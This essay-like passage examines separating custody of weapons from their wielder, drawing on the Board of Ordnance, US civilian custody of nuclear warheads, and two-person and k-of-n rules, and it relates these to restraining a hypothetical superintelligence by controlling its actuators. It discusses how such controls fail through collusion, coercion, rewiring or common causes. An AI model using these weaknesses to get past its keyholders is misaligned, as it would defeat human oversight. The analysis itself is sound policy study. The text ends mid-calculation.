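# Separating custody of destructive means from the force that wields them

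## Possession, authority and the ability to use a weapon

Armed forces strong enough to protect a society can also turn on it, and some have overthrown their own governments. States try to prevent this with laws, oaths, pay and careful selection of officers. Some states have also denied their forces sole control of the most destructive weapons. They can store the weapons with a separate body, require a second person's consent before use, or fit locks that need a code the user does not have. Nuclear weapons gave states their strongest reason to try all three methods, and the nuclear record is the best evidence of how well such arrangements work. Some proposals for restraining a very powerful AI use the same idea.

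### Custody, authority and ability

The *wielder* is the person, force or AI system that would use the destructive means. The *means* are the weapons, machines or materials the wielder needs to do the harm in question. *Custody* is physical possession of the means, and *authority* is the recognized right to order their use. A *keyholder* is anyone whose consent, code or act of release the wielder needs before using the means.

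Custody of a weapon and authority to use it often belong to different people, and neither guarantees the ability to fire it. In *Pressing the Button*, drawn from their study of the nine nuclear-armed states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) treat authority as a legal or political matter and ability as a physical and military one. Only the American President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. But the President holds no missiles, and a long chain of officers must act before any can be launched. A British missile submarine carries all the information its crew needs to launch, according to Narang (2019) in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications). The crew therefore has both custody and ability, whatever its orders are.

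A person can also have custody of a weapon and authority to use it but lack the ability. Suppose a general holds a bomb and has standing permission to use it if an attack cuts him off from the capital. Such advance permission for stated circumstances is called *predelegation*. If the bomb has a coded lock and the code is in the capital, the attack that gives him permission also leaves him unable to unlock the bomb. Peter Feaver and Kenneth Geers (2017) argue in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that predelegation is incompatible with coded locks, because the commander would need the weapon exactly when nobody could send the code.

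The wielder of a weapon could be an AI. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than any human or human organization at nearly every intellectual task, and a *guardian AI* is a superintelligence with a limited mandate to prevent catastrophes and enforce a few basic rules. No such system exists. If one did, it could affect the physical world only through *actuators*, which are devices such as drones, factories or power switches, or through people who did what it asked. Separate custody would mean that someone else held the actuators or something they needed to run.

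### The Board of Ordnance

England kept its munitions under a separate office for more than four centuries. The National Army Museum dates the Office of Ordnance to 1414 and its renaming as the Board of Ordnance to 1683. It served both the army and the navy. Tomlinson, in *Ordnance Building at the Tower of London*, quotes a description of it as the kingdom's "only standing and grand magazine" of the instruments of war. Command was divided as well as storage. According to *The Administrative Machinery of the British Army*, which covers the period of the American Revolution, the secretary at war issued the orders for marching and recruiting but had authority only over cavalry and infantry. Artillery and engineers came under the Master-General of the Ordnance.

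In practice, the Board was only partly separate from the army. The best witness is the minister who abolished it, Lord Panmure, the Secretary of State for War. Setting out his plan in the House of Lords in 1855, he explained that the Board's members held their posts directly from the Crown by letters patent, and that its Principal Storekeeper had the care of the Crown's guns, carriages, arms and ammunition. But the Master-General also commanded the artillery and the engineers, so the office that held the munitions had a fighting force of its own. The infantry carried its own muskets. The Master-General of the day, Lord Raglan, had also gone to command the army in the field, so one man headed both the Board and the force using its munitions. The government had to revive the lapsed post of deputy to cover for him.

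Panmure complained of delay. He said he had heard the same complaint throughout his six years as Secretary at War, and that every commission on army administration had made similar remarks. He also recalled sitting on a committee that asked whether anyone could take stock of the military stores and was told it would be almost impossible. This is a serious failing in a custodian, because without a count nobody can tell when stores are missing.

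Among the peers who replied to him, Lord Ellenborough objected to putting the whole patronage of the army in one man's hands, and he wanted a soldier in the Cabinet to advise ministers. He also thought it wrong in principle for the same person to direct military spending and to control it, and Lord Monteagle had a similar worry about the army's power to draw on the Treasury. The check these peers cared about was on spending, and none of them defended the Board as a safeguard against the army. The Board was abolished that same year, after the army's supply failures in the Crimean War.

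The Board's long life therefore shows that a state can keep separate custody of munitions for centuries, but it is weak evidence that the arrangement restrained the army, since nobody in that debate thought of it in those terms. Its end is more instructive, because wartime ministers saw the separation as an obstacle to supply and removed it.

### The argument for separation

The case for keeping the means away from the wielder rests on four premises:

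1. Without the means, the wielder is less dangerous.
2. The holder of the means cannot use them alone.
3. The holder would refuse an illegitimate request.
4. Two bodies conspire less easily than one.

If all four premises are true, neither a disloyal wielder nor a disloyal custodian can do the worst harm without first corrupting, deceiving or overpowering somebody else. Each premise has a standing objection.

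Taking away destructive means reduces only the danger of harms that require them. Soldiers without access to nuclear warheads can still stage a coup with rifles. They might also find a substitute or seize the warheads from their depot. The usual reply is that separation is worthwhile for the rarest and most destructive weapons because they are hard to replace, and that raiding a depot at least takes time and reveals the wielder's intentions. That seems right for nuclear warheads, but it is much less clear for means that a capable wielder could build for itself.

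Even a custodian who cannot use the weapons needs guards for them. A small guard could not stop the army from seizing the weapons, but a guard strong enough to do so would be a second armed force with the weapons in its possession. The Board of Ordnance, which had its own gunners, came closer to the second outcome. The state can avoid this dilemma by dividing components that are useless without each other, for example by giving warheads to one body and the missiles that deliver them to another. The custodian can then be reasonably well armed without becoming a complete nuclear force, provided it cannot acquire or improvise the missing half.

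The premise about refusal is probably the weakest of the four. Lewis and Tertrais report that at least one captain of an American missile submarine has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime. They do not think anyone should count on this, because they expect military discipline to make people follow an order to use nuclear weapons in the vast majority of cases. In the middle of a crisis, they think even a completely irrational order might go through. Their doubts concern troops in the same service as the wielder. A custodian who answers to a different superior has less to fear from refusing, but usually also knows less about the military situation and so has less reason to think the request is mistaken. An authentication code proves that the person giving the instruction has the legal right to give it, but not that the instruction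 is sane. A keyholder who consents to every properly authenticated request therefore protects only against impostors.

Two bodies guard against conspiracy better than one to the extent that they fail independently. A *common cause* is a single event, deception or pressure that makes several keyholders fail together. A false report of an incoming attack would reach both the custodian and the commander, and a head of government who appoints both can pressure both. The state can add keyholders, for instance through a *k-of-n rule*, under which any k of n keyholders must consent before release. A plotter then has to bribe more people, but a lie that convinces one keyholder may well convince the rest.

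Even if every premise holds, separate custody has another drawback. A custodian who can refuse a bad request can also refuse a good one, or may be asleep or dead when it arrives.

### The always/never dilemma

Feaver gave this tradeoff its standard name, the *always/never dilemma*. Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they properly order its use and never to work otherwise, but meeting either demand tends to make the other harder to meet. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, a dissertation on nuclear command in India, Pakistan and South Africa, follows Feaver in dividing the problem into three requirements. Weapons must be reliable, so that a valid order leads to a launch; safe, so that they do not go off by accident; and secure, so that nobody uses them without permission.

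The main threat to reliability is *decapitation*, an enemy first strike that destroys the weapons or cuts the leaders off from them. To guard against it, a state wants many people able to fire quickly and with few formalities. Security against unauthorized use calls for the opposite, but every extra authorization takes time and adds a point at which a valid order can get lost. Arceneaux describes two routes to unauthorized use. A rogue officer may set out to defy national policy, or a field commander with lawful launch authority may see his position about to fall and fire without consulting anyone because he would otherwise lose the weapons to the enemy. Careful selection may screen out the rogue officer, but it does little about the field commander, who may be perfectly loyal.

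Feaver and Geers add a third demand to "always" and "never": civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones. Separate custody under a civilian storekeeper helps meet this demand and "never", but makes "always" harder to meet.

States settle the dilemma, deliberately or not, by deciding who has the ability to use the weapons. Political leaders keep that ability for themselves under *assertive control*, while military commanders have it under *delegative control*. If communications break down, weapons in an assertive system tend to go unused, whereas a delegative system tends to "fail deadly", because the people holding the weapons can fire them and may believe that they should. Predelegation pushes a system towards the delegative end. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with predelegated authority must be able to issue an order that everyone below him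 accepts as genuine. He can therefore make an unauthorized launch look authorized, and the safeguard against this is his own integrity. They write that as many as seven senior American commanders had this kind of authority between the Eisenhower and Ford presidencies.

Countries also move between assertive and delegative control. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) traces American custody policy from assertive in the 1940s, when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the warheads, to delegative by the mid-1950s and partly back after 1959.

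Narang and Arceneaux both object that the contrast is too static. The military has to deliver the weapon, so any state that wants to be able to use its arsenal must give the military that ability at some point, and the useful question is when. Arceneaux sorts states by whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one, and calls the middle group *conditional*. This is a good amendment, but it raises a problem for anyone who favours separate custody. A country may store its warheads and missiles apart for decades and then join them within days, while its officers are under extreme pressure, so the peacetime arrangement is a poor guide to who could fire during a crisis.

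### Administrative, physical and technical controls

The tools for keeping or handing over the ability to use a weapon fall into three groups. Administrative controls are rules and procedures that set who may order what, who must confirm it, and what each unit does in each contingency. Physical controls separate a weapon's parts. A state can store a warhead apart from its detonating device, or apart from the missile or aircraft that carries it, and can keep the parts close together for speed or far apart to hinder theft and unauthorized assembly. Technical controls are locks. The best known is the *permissive action link* (PAL), a lock in the weapon that keeps it from being armed until someone enters the right code. Other locks secure the storage container, or block the missile's launch without locking the warhead.

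Arceneaux uses these controls as visible signs of the kind of system a state has:

| | Assertive | Conditional | Delegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative controls | Leaders keep the ability to use | Leaders keep it in peacetime and pass it down in a crisis | Commanders have it at all times |
| Physical controls | Parts separate and dispersed | Parts close to one another | Weapons assembled and joined to their launchers |
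| Technical controls | Extensive coded locks or equivalents | Locks that users can bypass | Few or none |
| When the ability passes down | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | In peacetime |
| Main danger | Decapitation | Unintended escalation | Accident or unauthorized use |

Separate storage is a physical control, and a coded lock is a technical one. The *two-person rule*, which bars anyone from handling or releasing the means without a second authorized person taking part, is basically administrative, though states often build it into hardware with paired keys or split codes. Each kind of control fails differently. A procedure fails when people ignore it. Separate storage stops working once someone has brought the parts together, even if the order to do so was a bad one. A coded lock can still work when a disloyal unit has the complete weapon, so it can preserve leaders' control deeper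 into a crisis than storage can, though Narang notes that even modern coded locks only delay a determined holder.

### Chains of command and rival forces

A chain of command also puts many people between a decision and an explosion, but it differs from separate custody in what those people owe to the person asking. A subordinate has a duty to carry out a lawful order and normally does so, whereas a custodian outside the chain answers to someone else and has a recognized right to refuse. Some arrangements fall in between. Lewis and Tertrais mention systems with two separate chains, one for launchers and one for warheads. This division guards well against a mutiny in either chain but gives no protection against the person who commands both, usually the head of government.

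States have also restrained armies by setting up a second force to balance the first, such as a palace guard or a party militia. Each force can fight on its own, and the prospect of fighting the other restrains it. Under separate custody, neither side has a complete weapon, so the custodian can stop the wielder by withholding its part and doesn't have to win a battle, provided its stores can survive a raid. The Board of Ordnance combined the two arrangements, since in a quarrel with the infantry it could have withheld powder and shot or turned its own guns on them.

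## Civilian custody of American nuclear warheads, 1946 to 1967

From the end of 1946 until 1951, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held the core of every American nuclear weapon, except during short military exercises. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) counts about 1,000 bombs when Dwight Eisenhower became President in 1953, all but a few dozen of them in AEC custody. When Eisenhower left office in 1961, there were about 18,000, and the military controlled 90% of them. Wellerstein finds that this change came from a great many small presidential decisions, each giving the military a little more custody, rather than from a single one. The military took over the remaining weapons in 1967.

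### What the 1946 Act gave the AEC

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was an Army organization, and after the war Congress had to decide what would replace it. Under the May-Johnson bill, serving officers could have sat on the new agency's governing board and filled its two top executive posts. Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made them responsible for developing, manufacturing and keeping nuclear weapons. The armed services dealt with the commissioners on policy through a Military Liaison Committee, and an officer headed the AEC's military division.

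The fullest government account of what followed is the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). It gives several motives for choosing a civilian agency. Supporters hoped to win the cooperation of scientists, encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy and make a better impression abroad. They also held it as a constitutional principle that civilians who answered to the President should control so powerful a force. Wellerstein adds that supporters feared a military complex would start an unthinking arms race and pre-empt democratic decisions. The risk that a general would drop a bomb without permission was at most a small part of the case.

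The Act also allowed the President to direct the AEC "from time to time" to hand fissile material or weapons to the services, for whatever use he thought national defence required, without the agreement of the commissioners or Congress. Presidents later used this clause to empty the AEC's stores. Civilian custody provided some legal check on the armed forces, because the AEC could refuse a general, but it provided none on the President who commanded them. When Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, it kept the clause almost unchanged.

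### Cores, assemblies and storage sites

Separate custody was practical because one holder could keep an early bomb's core while another kept the rest. The core was a small piece of plutonium or uranium at the centre of a large ball of high explosive, with detonators, batteries and a casing around it. The explosive squeezed the core until a nuclear chain reaction ran through it. The bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without the core, which crews could leave out until shortly before use. Officials called the core, in its removable capsule, the nuclear component, and everything else the non-nuclear assembly.

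At first the commissioners had few weapons to guard. When they briefed President Truman in April 1947, he was shocked to learn that the country had about 13 weapons, none assembled, and no competent team to assemble them. Wellerstein estimates that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks or longer to mount.

The AEC kept both capsules and assemblies at a few storage sites in the United States, but employed few of the people who worked there. At one permanent site, code-named Baker, the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary counts 11 AEC staff and about 500 military personnel. The military personnel included two assembly teams of 77 men each, about 200 guards, and technical and administrative staff. They belonged to the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint organization of the services, and they inspected, maintained and guarded the weapons under AEC supervision.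 The other sites worked the same way from 1949. The AEC had too few staff to run the sites without them and had no plan to replace them.

To release the weapons, the President had to issue a directive. The AEC and the Department of Defense then each had to notify their field offices, which notified the storage sites, where staff handed over the weapons. In 1953 the AEC estimated that an order would reach the sites twelve minutes after the President acted. Roger Kyes, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, thought this estimate assumed ideal conditions, because in an emergency officials would have to reach many people in widely scattered places.

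### The 1948 dispute

The armed services had been asking for custody since the last weeks of 1946. Their request became urgent in 1948, when Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany but kept the atomic bombs in the United States.

James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, argued for military custody. General Kenneth Nichols, the head of the Special Weapons Project, made the fullest case for it in a memorandum he drafted that spring. Nichols wanted a single chain of authority from the President, as commander-in-chief, down to the units that would fight. He argued that if two authorities controlled one function, confusion might leave an essential task undone. He also argued that planners had to know where each weapon was and what condition it was in, and that the men who would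 use a weapon in battle could not trust it to work unless they had handled and repaired it. Forrestal added that an enemy might attack before the transfer to the military was complete. He assured Truman that the services did not want to take the decision on use away from him, but he thought it unwise to rely on anyone but the user of a weapon to keep it in working order.

David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, argued for civilian custody on technical and political grounds. The technical argument came largely from Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, who considered the weapons too complicated for soldiers to maintain and argued that skilled inspection of the stockpile helped scientists improve the designs. The political argument was that the bomb had international consequences that no ordinary weapon had, and that the 1946 Act had already settled who should keep it. Wellerstein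 finds in Lilienthal's journals that he also thought the military far too eager to use the bomb and wanted to defend the territory of a young agency.

The technical case for civilian custody was already weak. Donald Carpenter, the civilian chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, visited the sites in May and concluded that the military could do everything custody required except the scientific work of improving designs. For that work, he thought, the AEC could be given access. In June Lilienthal conceded that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at military bases overseas, though he did not concede custody of the stockpile at home. The concession mattered later because the military's next requests were for weapons abroad.

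Truman heard Forrestal and Lilienthal on 21 July 1948 and sided with Lilienthal. Three days later he said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities. His formal reply to Forrestal cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapon research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement, and the state of the world. He also told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

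Truman had been blunter on 15 July, when, according to Forrestal's diary, he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to choose the moment for dropping a bomb. This remark comes closer than anything else he or the two sides said that summer to treating custody as a guard against unauthorized use. Truman was also angry with the services, which were quarrelling with one another and ignoring his instructions. His budget director, James Webb, had told Lilienthal in May that giving atomic bombs to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect.

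Civilian custody also partly made up for the lack of a rule on who could order an atomic attack. According to an article in the online magazine CrimeReads, Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, asked in 1948 whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff could authorize atomic attacks themselves or whether the decision was for the President or some other official. The government had no policy on this until that September, when a National Security Council paper reserved the decision to the President. Before then, whoever had the right to order an attack, the military would first have had to ask Truman for the bombs.

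### From training parts to complete bombs, 1950 to 1953

Lilienthal left the AEC early in 1950, and by that spring the agency was considering whether to hand over the non-nuclear assemblies. On 14 June Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 assemblies for training. Eleven days later North Korea invaded the South. Truman then approved the storage of further assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, and by the end of July 89 sets were in Britain. The argument for these transfers was that assemblies were bulky and military airlift was scarce. If the assemblies were already at the bases, fast aircraft would need to bring only the capsules.

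This first breach nonetheless gave the United States its strongest physical separation. The Air Force and Navy kept assemblies near the places from which they would attack, while the AEC kept the capsules across an ocean. A bomber commander in England could not have made a plutonium core or seized one. He would have needed people on another continent to release the capsules and fly them to him.

Truman gave up some civilian custody of the weapons in April 1951, while the Korean War was going badly. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, called the White House after finding out that the Joint Chiefs had asked for a small number of complete weapons. When Dean met Truman on 6 April, the President had already decided to approve the request. Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody of the weapons.

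The transfer involved nine weapons, which matches the number in military custody at the end of that June. Published accounts are vague about the figure, partly because censors removed it from some of the documents. Truman authorized the transfer on 6 April, but the weapons did not go to Guam until late June, once the services had settled the arrangements. The figure of nine is a little hard to reconcile with Wellerstein's "few dozen" for the start of 1953, since the year-end counts show no increase until after June 1953. On either figure, the military still had only a few per cent of the stockpile.

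In 1961, the White House aide Sam Belk sent President Kennedy's national security adviser the AEC's history of the dispute (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). In it, Dean describes the transfer as the end of the AEC's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the AEC's official history, likewise calls that spring's events a break in civilian custody. Feaver, in *Guarding the guardians*, dates the break to the whole period from 1950 to 1952. This seems more accurate, because the transfer of the nine bombs was one of several steps.

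In another episode that spring, the AEC offered the military more capsules than the Joint Chiefs would accept. The AEC and the Military Liaison Committee jointly proposed transferring enough to match every assembly already in military hands, but the Joint Chiefs rejected the proposal as "untimely". Dean himself had said in March that AEC custody was an empty concept, since the military already did so much of the work.

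The Joint Chiefs reopened the question of custody in December 1951, and on 10 September 1952 Truman approved a general formula. The Department of Defense would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as the Department needed "to assure operational flexibility and military readiness". The AEC would keep the rest. The formula set no ceiling, so the military could claim a larger share by revising its war plans. It also made the Department responsible for physical security at every storage site, including the AEC's own.

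Truman was still cautious about sending weapons abroad. When the Joint Chiefs proposed a long list of overseas storage sites in 1952, he replied that the services had assured him they could fly components out promptly, and that unless they had overstated this ability, the numbers already authorized should be enough. The Joint Chiefs answered that once fighting began, enemy action and broken communications would delay any delivery to the front. Both points were reasonable, but the services had justified partial deployment by citing fast transport, which they now argued could not be relied on in a war.

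### Eisenhower's transfers

In the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons* (1953), the Acting Secretary of Defense asked for custody of every completed weapon. He argued from the premise that atomic weapons are "not basically different from other weapons". Lilienthal had argued from the opposite premise, and much of the old disagreement stemmed from this difference.

Eisenhower granted much of the request. On 20 June 1953 he let the military have capsules to match its assemblies wherever the United States alone could decide on deployment, which in practice meant Guam and aircraft carriers. Complete weapons for Britain and permission to store them in West Germany followed in 1954. In December 1954 he approved a plan to spread weapons among operating bases at home and abroad.

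Declassified counts for the end of each fiscal year, in June, show the effect:

| Year | With the AEC | With the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The AEC had more than three times as many weapons in 1959 as in 1953, but its share of the arsenal fell sharply because factories were producing thousands of new weapons and Eisenhower was sending most of them to the military. The AEC's stores grew even as it lost control of the arsenal, which may be one reason the matter never came to a confrontation.

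The largest weapons were an exception for a few years. After the AEC objected to giving up thermonuclear bombs, Eisenhower decided in August 1955 that the AEC should keep custody of any weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, even at a military base. An agreement that September required AEC custodians to live on the bases and keep the capsules in AEC-controlled structures. Nobody could arm a bomb by inserting its capsule unless a custodian approved and was present, so these civilians were keyholders in the full sense.

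The exceptions weakened the rule from the start. Base personnel could take possession of the components for maintenance and readiness exercises. A commander who judged that there was an emergency could have the bombs loaded into aircraft, though not yet their capsules. The custodians also depended largely on military communications, so they would usually have heard about an emergency from the people who wanted the weapons.

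Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, in April 1956 that dual custody of these weapons served no real purpose. He pointed out that crews had to install the capsule in the high-yield designs of the time before they loaded the bomb, so an aircraft that left its base with an incomplete weapon would have to land again before it could attack. He also warned that the presence of a civilian custodian aboard a warship, even one with a good cover story, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. Wilson proposed that military commanders act as custodians on the AEC's behalf, arguing that they would obey its restrictions as well as any civilian.

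In June 1956 the AEC accepted military officers as custodians of the capsules for ships and transport, and in February 1957 Eisenhower extended the arrangement to every base with high-yield weapons. The AEC still had legal custody, but the arrangement no longer made a civilian responsible for keeping the capsules from the military.

Eisenhower also changed the rules for emergencies, after a practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in authorizing transfers and notifying the sites. From 1956, a senior military commander could trigger the automatic transfer of all finished weapons in AEC custody by declaring a defence emergency. The AEC's custodians would learn of the declaration through military channels and hand over the weapons without waiting for the President.

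When Eisenhower approved this procedure in April 1956, he also authorized in advance the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. Wellerstein writes that in 1957 Eisenhower issued directives allowing field commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain other situations without his explicit approval. By the late 1950s some commanders had both the weapons and this predelegated authority, so the main remaining safeguards were their orders and discipline.

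The last exception ended in February 1959, when Eisenhower gave the military custody of high-yield weapons at its bases. This left the AEC with a reserve that the Joint Chiefs controlled. In 1960 a new procedure ended automatic transfer and required an order from the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority, authenticated by a code word. Each AEC custodian had to release his weapons immediately on receiving written notice of the order with the right code word. He could detect a forged order but had no right to question a genuine one. The Department of Defense would tell the President once the order had gone out. By fiscal year 1961 the AEC had less than 10% of the stockpile, according to the paper that Belk forwarded. Civilian custody formally ended with an agreement of 10 March 1967 on the transfer of all finished weapons to the Department of Defense.

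### Readiness, resolve and sealed weapons

Wellerstein attributes the change to three intertwined causes: the strategic situation made speed especially important, the AEC resisted less, and weapons became harder to keep separate from their cores and launchers.

The demand for readiness has the most evidence behind it. Truman's first overseas transfers came within weeks of the invasion of South Korea, and Eisenhower's followed the growth of a Soviet arsenal that could strike first. The Department of Defense used much the same arguments in 1953 as Forrestal had used in 1948, but a delay of several hours had become far more dangerous. In 1955 the Joint Chiefs argued that spreading the weapons out would make the stockpile less vulnerable to attack, and that commanders planned to use most of their allotted weapons in the first few days of a war. Each time, the President gave a little more weight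 to the "always" side of the *always/never dilemma*.

Readiness does not easily explain, however, why the Joint Chiefs refused the capsules in 1951. Much of the Department of Defense's 1953 statement is about administration: duplicated facilities, complicated coordination, and too many outsiders with access to war plans. Officials who wanted a simpler organization had good reason to describe their wish as a military necessity, much as Panmure had described his a century earlier.

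The AEC's resolve weakened unevenly. When Strauss suggested in December 1954 that the AEC should keep custody of weapons at military bases, the Commission sided with the Secretary of Defense against its chairman. But it could still resist effectively, and its objection to giving up thermonuclear weapons then delayed their transfer by more than three years. The AEC's paper dates the end of any concerted effort to keep custody to the spring of 1956, though Belk read the same paper in 1961 as a clumsy plea to retain it. A more basic problem was that the AEC could only try to persuade the President. In April 1951, Truman decided on the first transfer of complete weapons before he had heard from Dean.

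Changes in weapon design only partly explain the shift to military custody. In later designs, engineers sealed the nuclear material permanently inside the weapon, which left no capsule for a civilian to keep, but most of the important transfers came earlier. The assemblies of 1950, the nine bombs of 1951 and the capsules of 1953 all belonged to designs with removable capsules, as did the high-yield bombs that Wilson complained about in 1956. Eisenhower had also begun to give the military capsules and assemblies together, and a removable core is no barrier when one holder has both parts. Sealed weapons made the shift hard to reverse, but it was already under way.

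Wellerstein goes further and argues that the designs could have preserved separation if civilian custody had been the main concern. American practice elsewhere supports him, because engineers and officers found ways to separate custody from use where the law required it. The law barred the government from giving allied forces custody of its nuclear weapons, so American detachments had to keep control of weapons intended for allied use. For sealed weapons, the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary explains, the American custodian kept the arming plug, a removable part that the weapon needed to detonate. With the Nike Hercules air-defence missile, the custodian also kept the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. The same rule applied to National Guard units, which belonged to the states. As late as January 1969, these units manned more than half of the active air defences in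 the continental United States, and a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug.

A defender of the military's position could answer that a plug is a poorer barrier than a core, because a skilled technician might be able to copy or bypass a plug, but nobody at an air base can make plutonium. Custodians would also have been needed at every base and on every ship, and by the 1960s the United States had thousands of weapons at hundreds of places. For some missiles, removing a vital part would have delayed the launch too long. These objections show that civilian custody of sealed weapons would have been slow and expensive, but not that it was impossible. Wellerstein's claim therefore holds if it is only that such custody was possible. The government later turned to coded locks, which needed no custodian beside the weapon.

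### A barrier guarded by soldiers

When civilian custody was at its height, 200 armed soldiers guarded the weapons at Site Baker and 11 civilians supervised them. The civilians could not have stopped the soldiers from taking the weapons, and the soldiers knew how to assemble the bombs. Civilian custody was therefore only a legal barrier against a revolt by the armed forces as a whole.

Civilian custody offered more protection against a smaller conspiracy. The Special Weapons Project guarded the stores, while the Air Force's bomber units would have dropped the bombs. A rogue bomber commander would have had to win over or overpower the garrison at a storage site as well as his own crews. Part of this protection came from the division between two military organizations and had little to do with the AEC. That part could outlast the AEC's role, though in a weaker form. Special weapons units continued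 to store weapons at the bases and release them to bomber crews only on proper authority, but they increasingly served beside those crews and answered to the same senior commanders.

Even 11 civilians provided some control by the standard the Department of Defense later used to define American custody of weapons for its allies. That standard required enough control that nobody could obtain a weapon without authorization except by "an act of force". An officer who took a capsule from the civilians without a presidential order could not have called it a routine movement of stores or a misunderstanding, and his subordinates would have known that they were breaking the law. This matters most when a plot depends on the obedience of people who do not know about it, and very little when the whole garrison is involved.

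Wellerstein thinks civilian custody had a broader effect, fostering a different attitude to the weapons. He concedes that the AEC neither kept the stockpile to a reasonable size nor guaranteed that the military could not run amok. But he thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to treat the bomb as special. If they had not, he suspects, a more cavalier approach to atomic strikes during the crises in Europe and Asia might have ended in disaster.

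This is plausible but hard to test, because other things also limited the use of the early bombs. In 1948 the Air Force could count on only two assembly teams, and each needed 24 to 36 hours to prepare one bomb, so even a commander with full custody could not have launched a sudden atomic attack. Truman was also reluctant to use the weapon, and presumably would have been no matter who stored it. The best evidence that custody had its own effect is that the military had to go to the President before moving a capsule, and each request made him consider how many weapons it needed, where, and why. He refused outright in 1948, and in 1952 he sent the Joint Chiefs back to justify their list. Automatic transfer and predelegation later made many such requests unnecessary.

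## Two-person rules and how much they protect

Once the armed services had custody of the warheads, much of the protection against misuse came from making soldiers work in pairs. The term *two-person rule* covers three arrangements that people often confuse. A second person may watch, may have to consent, or may hold half of a secret that the first person needs.

### Watching, consenting and splitting a secret

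American bomber bases use watchers. The area around a nuclear weapon is a "no-lone zone", where nobody may be alone. Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* describes an airman at the single entrance who checks that everyone entering is authorized and keeps count of the people inside. A watcher has no key, so work on the weapon can go ahead without his agreement. He is useful only if he pays attention, knows the task well enough to notice a wrong step, and is willing to intervene.

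A partner who must consent gives more protection, because nothing happens if he does nothing. Two officers staff each launch centre for American land-based missiles, and they must turn their switches at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach. An officer who distrusts his partner only has to leave his own switches alone, and doesn't have to overpower or report him. But this protection relies on equipment that checks for both consents, and someone who could rewire that equipment wouldn't need a partner.

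If two people each know only half of a code, neither can get the other half by rewiring the console. Some weapon locks use split codes for this reason. But an armed officer can force his partner to reveal half a code as easily as to turn a switch. And once one person has seen both halves, the split gives no protection until someone changes the code.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a recent draft standard for AI companies, uses all three arrangements. It describes how a company could protect its most powerful models from the best-equipped states. It uses the definition of dual authorization from NIST, the American standards agency, under which two authorized individuals must approve an action. The standard applies this rule especially to operations on the models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. A company can enforce the rule with split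 cryptographic secrets or with software that requires several approvals. The standard also includes a watching rule, which requires two authorized people to be present in the secure areas at all times.

The NIST text warns that the two people may collude, and suggests rotating the duty. Rotation makes it harder for a conspirator to count on a particular partner, though it gives the duty to more people. The text also warns that requiring two approvals can be dangerous when public safety needs an immediate response. Thiergart and colleagues favour dual authorization partly because private companies cannot vet their staff well enough to trust one person against a sophisticated adversary. But companies can vet the second person no better, so the rule only partly makes up for weak vetting.

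### From a launch order to a launch

*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how American crews receive and carry out a launch order. The Pentagon's command centre sends the crews an order with an unlock code. Each crew opens a safe and compares the code inside with the one it received. If the codes match, a land-based crew enters the targets and launches. On a submarine, two senior officers must first take the firing key from a safe.

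Ten people, working as five crews of two, control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. Normally the crews also lack the unlock code, so the two-person rule is only one of several barriers. Blair and colleagues worry that after a first limited strike, a President who fears losing contact might send a universal unlock code, which would let crews fire all their remaining missiles. Replacing the codes to restore the barrier often takes a full day at a missile base and can take weeks for a submarine at sea. Until that is done, a few people acting together could launch more missiles without a fresh presidential order.

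### The arithmetic of k-of-n rules

A simple calculation with invented probabilities can illustrate how much extra keyholders help under different rules. Suppose each keyholder has a 0.01 probability of wrongly consenting to an improper request and a 0.05 probability of being unavailable for a proper one. Suppose also that keyholders fail independently and that anyone available consents to a proper request.

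Under a two-of-two rule, an improper request succeeds only if both keyholders wrongly consent, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A proper request fails if either keyholder is unavailable, which has probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Compared with a single keyholder, the rule makes an improper request a hundred times less likely to succeed but nearly doubles the chance that a proper request fails.

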